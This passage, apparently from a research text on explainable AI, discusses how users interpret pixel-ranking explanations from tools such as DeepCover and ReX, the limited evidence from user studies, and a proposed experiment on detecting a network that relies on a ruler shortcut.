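The exact order probably matters less for ranked pixels than for ranked lines of code, because a person can take in a highlighted region at a glance. But the result may be harder to understand, because a programmer can read a suspicious line, run it and inspect its variables, while a highlighted face comes with no readable rule linking it to "cowboy hat". Users may also accept an explanation because it fits what they expected, much as the students searched for lines that matched their theories. Explanation tools could reduce this risk by letting users hide or edit a region and see the new label immediately. They could also show the masked variants used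 to compute a score, which would give users the kind of reasons the students asked for.

There is little direct evidence about people using DeepCover or ReX. In 2020 Sun and colleagues chose not to use human judges. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* leaves open whether a minimal sufficient set is a good explanation for a person. The four participants in Carter and colleagues' experiment were asked to recognise the object from a few pixels, not to explain the network's answer. The user study of structured attention graphs described earlier came closer to direct evidence, because its participants predicted how a network would respond to masked images. However, it tested a different tool.

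A more useful experiment would train one network to rely on a known shortcut, such as a ruler, and another to avoid it. Participants would try to identify the faulty network using ReX, another explanation tool, or only the photographs and labels. They would then predict both networks' answers to new, unmasked photographs. This would test whether they had understood the shortcut or only noticed a highlighted ruler.
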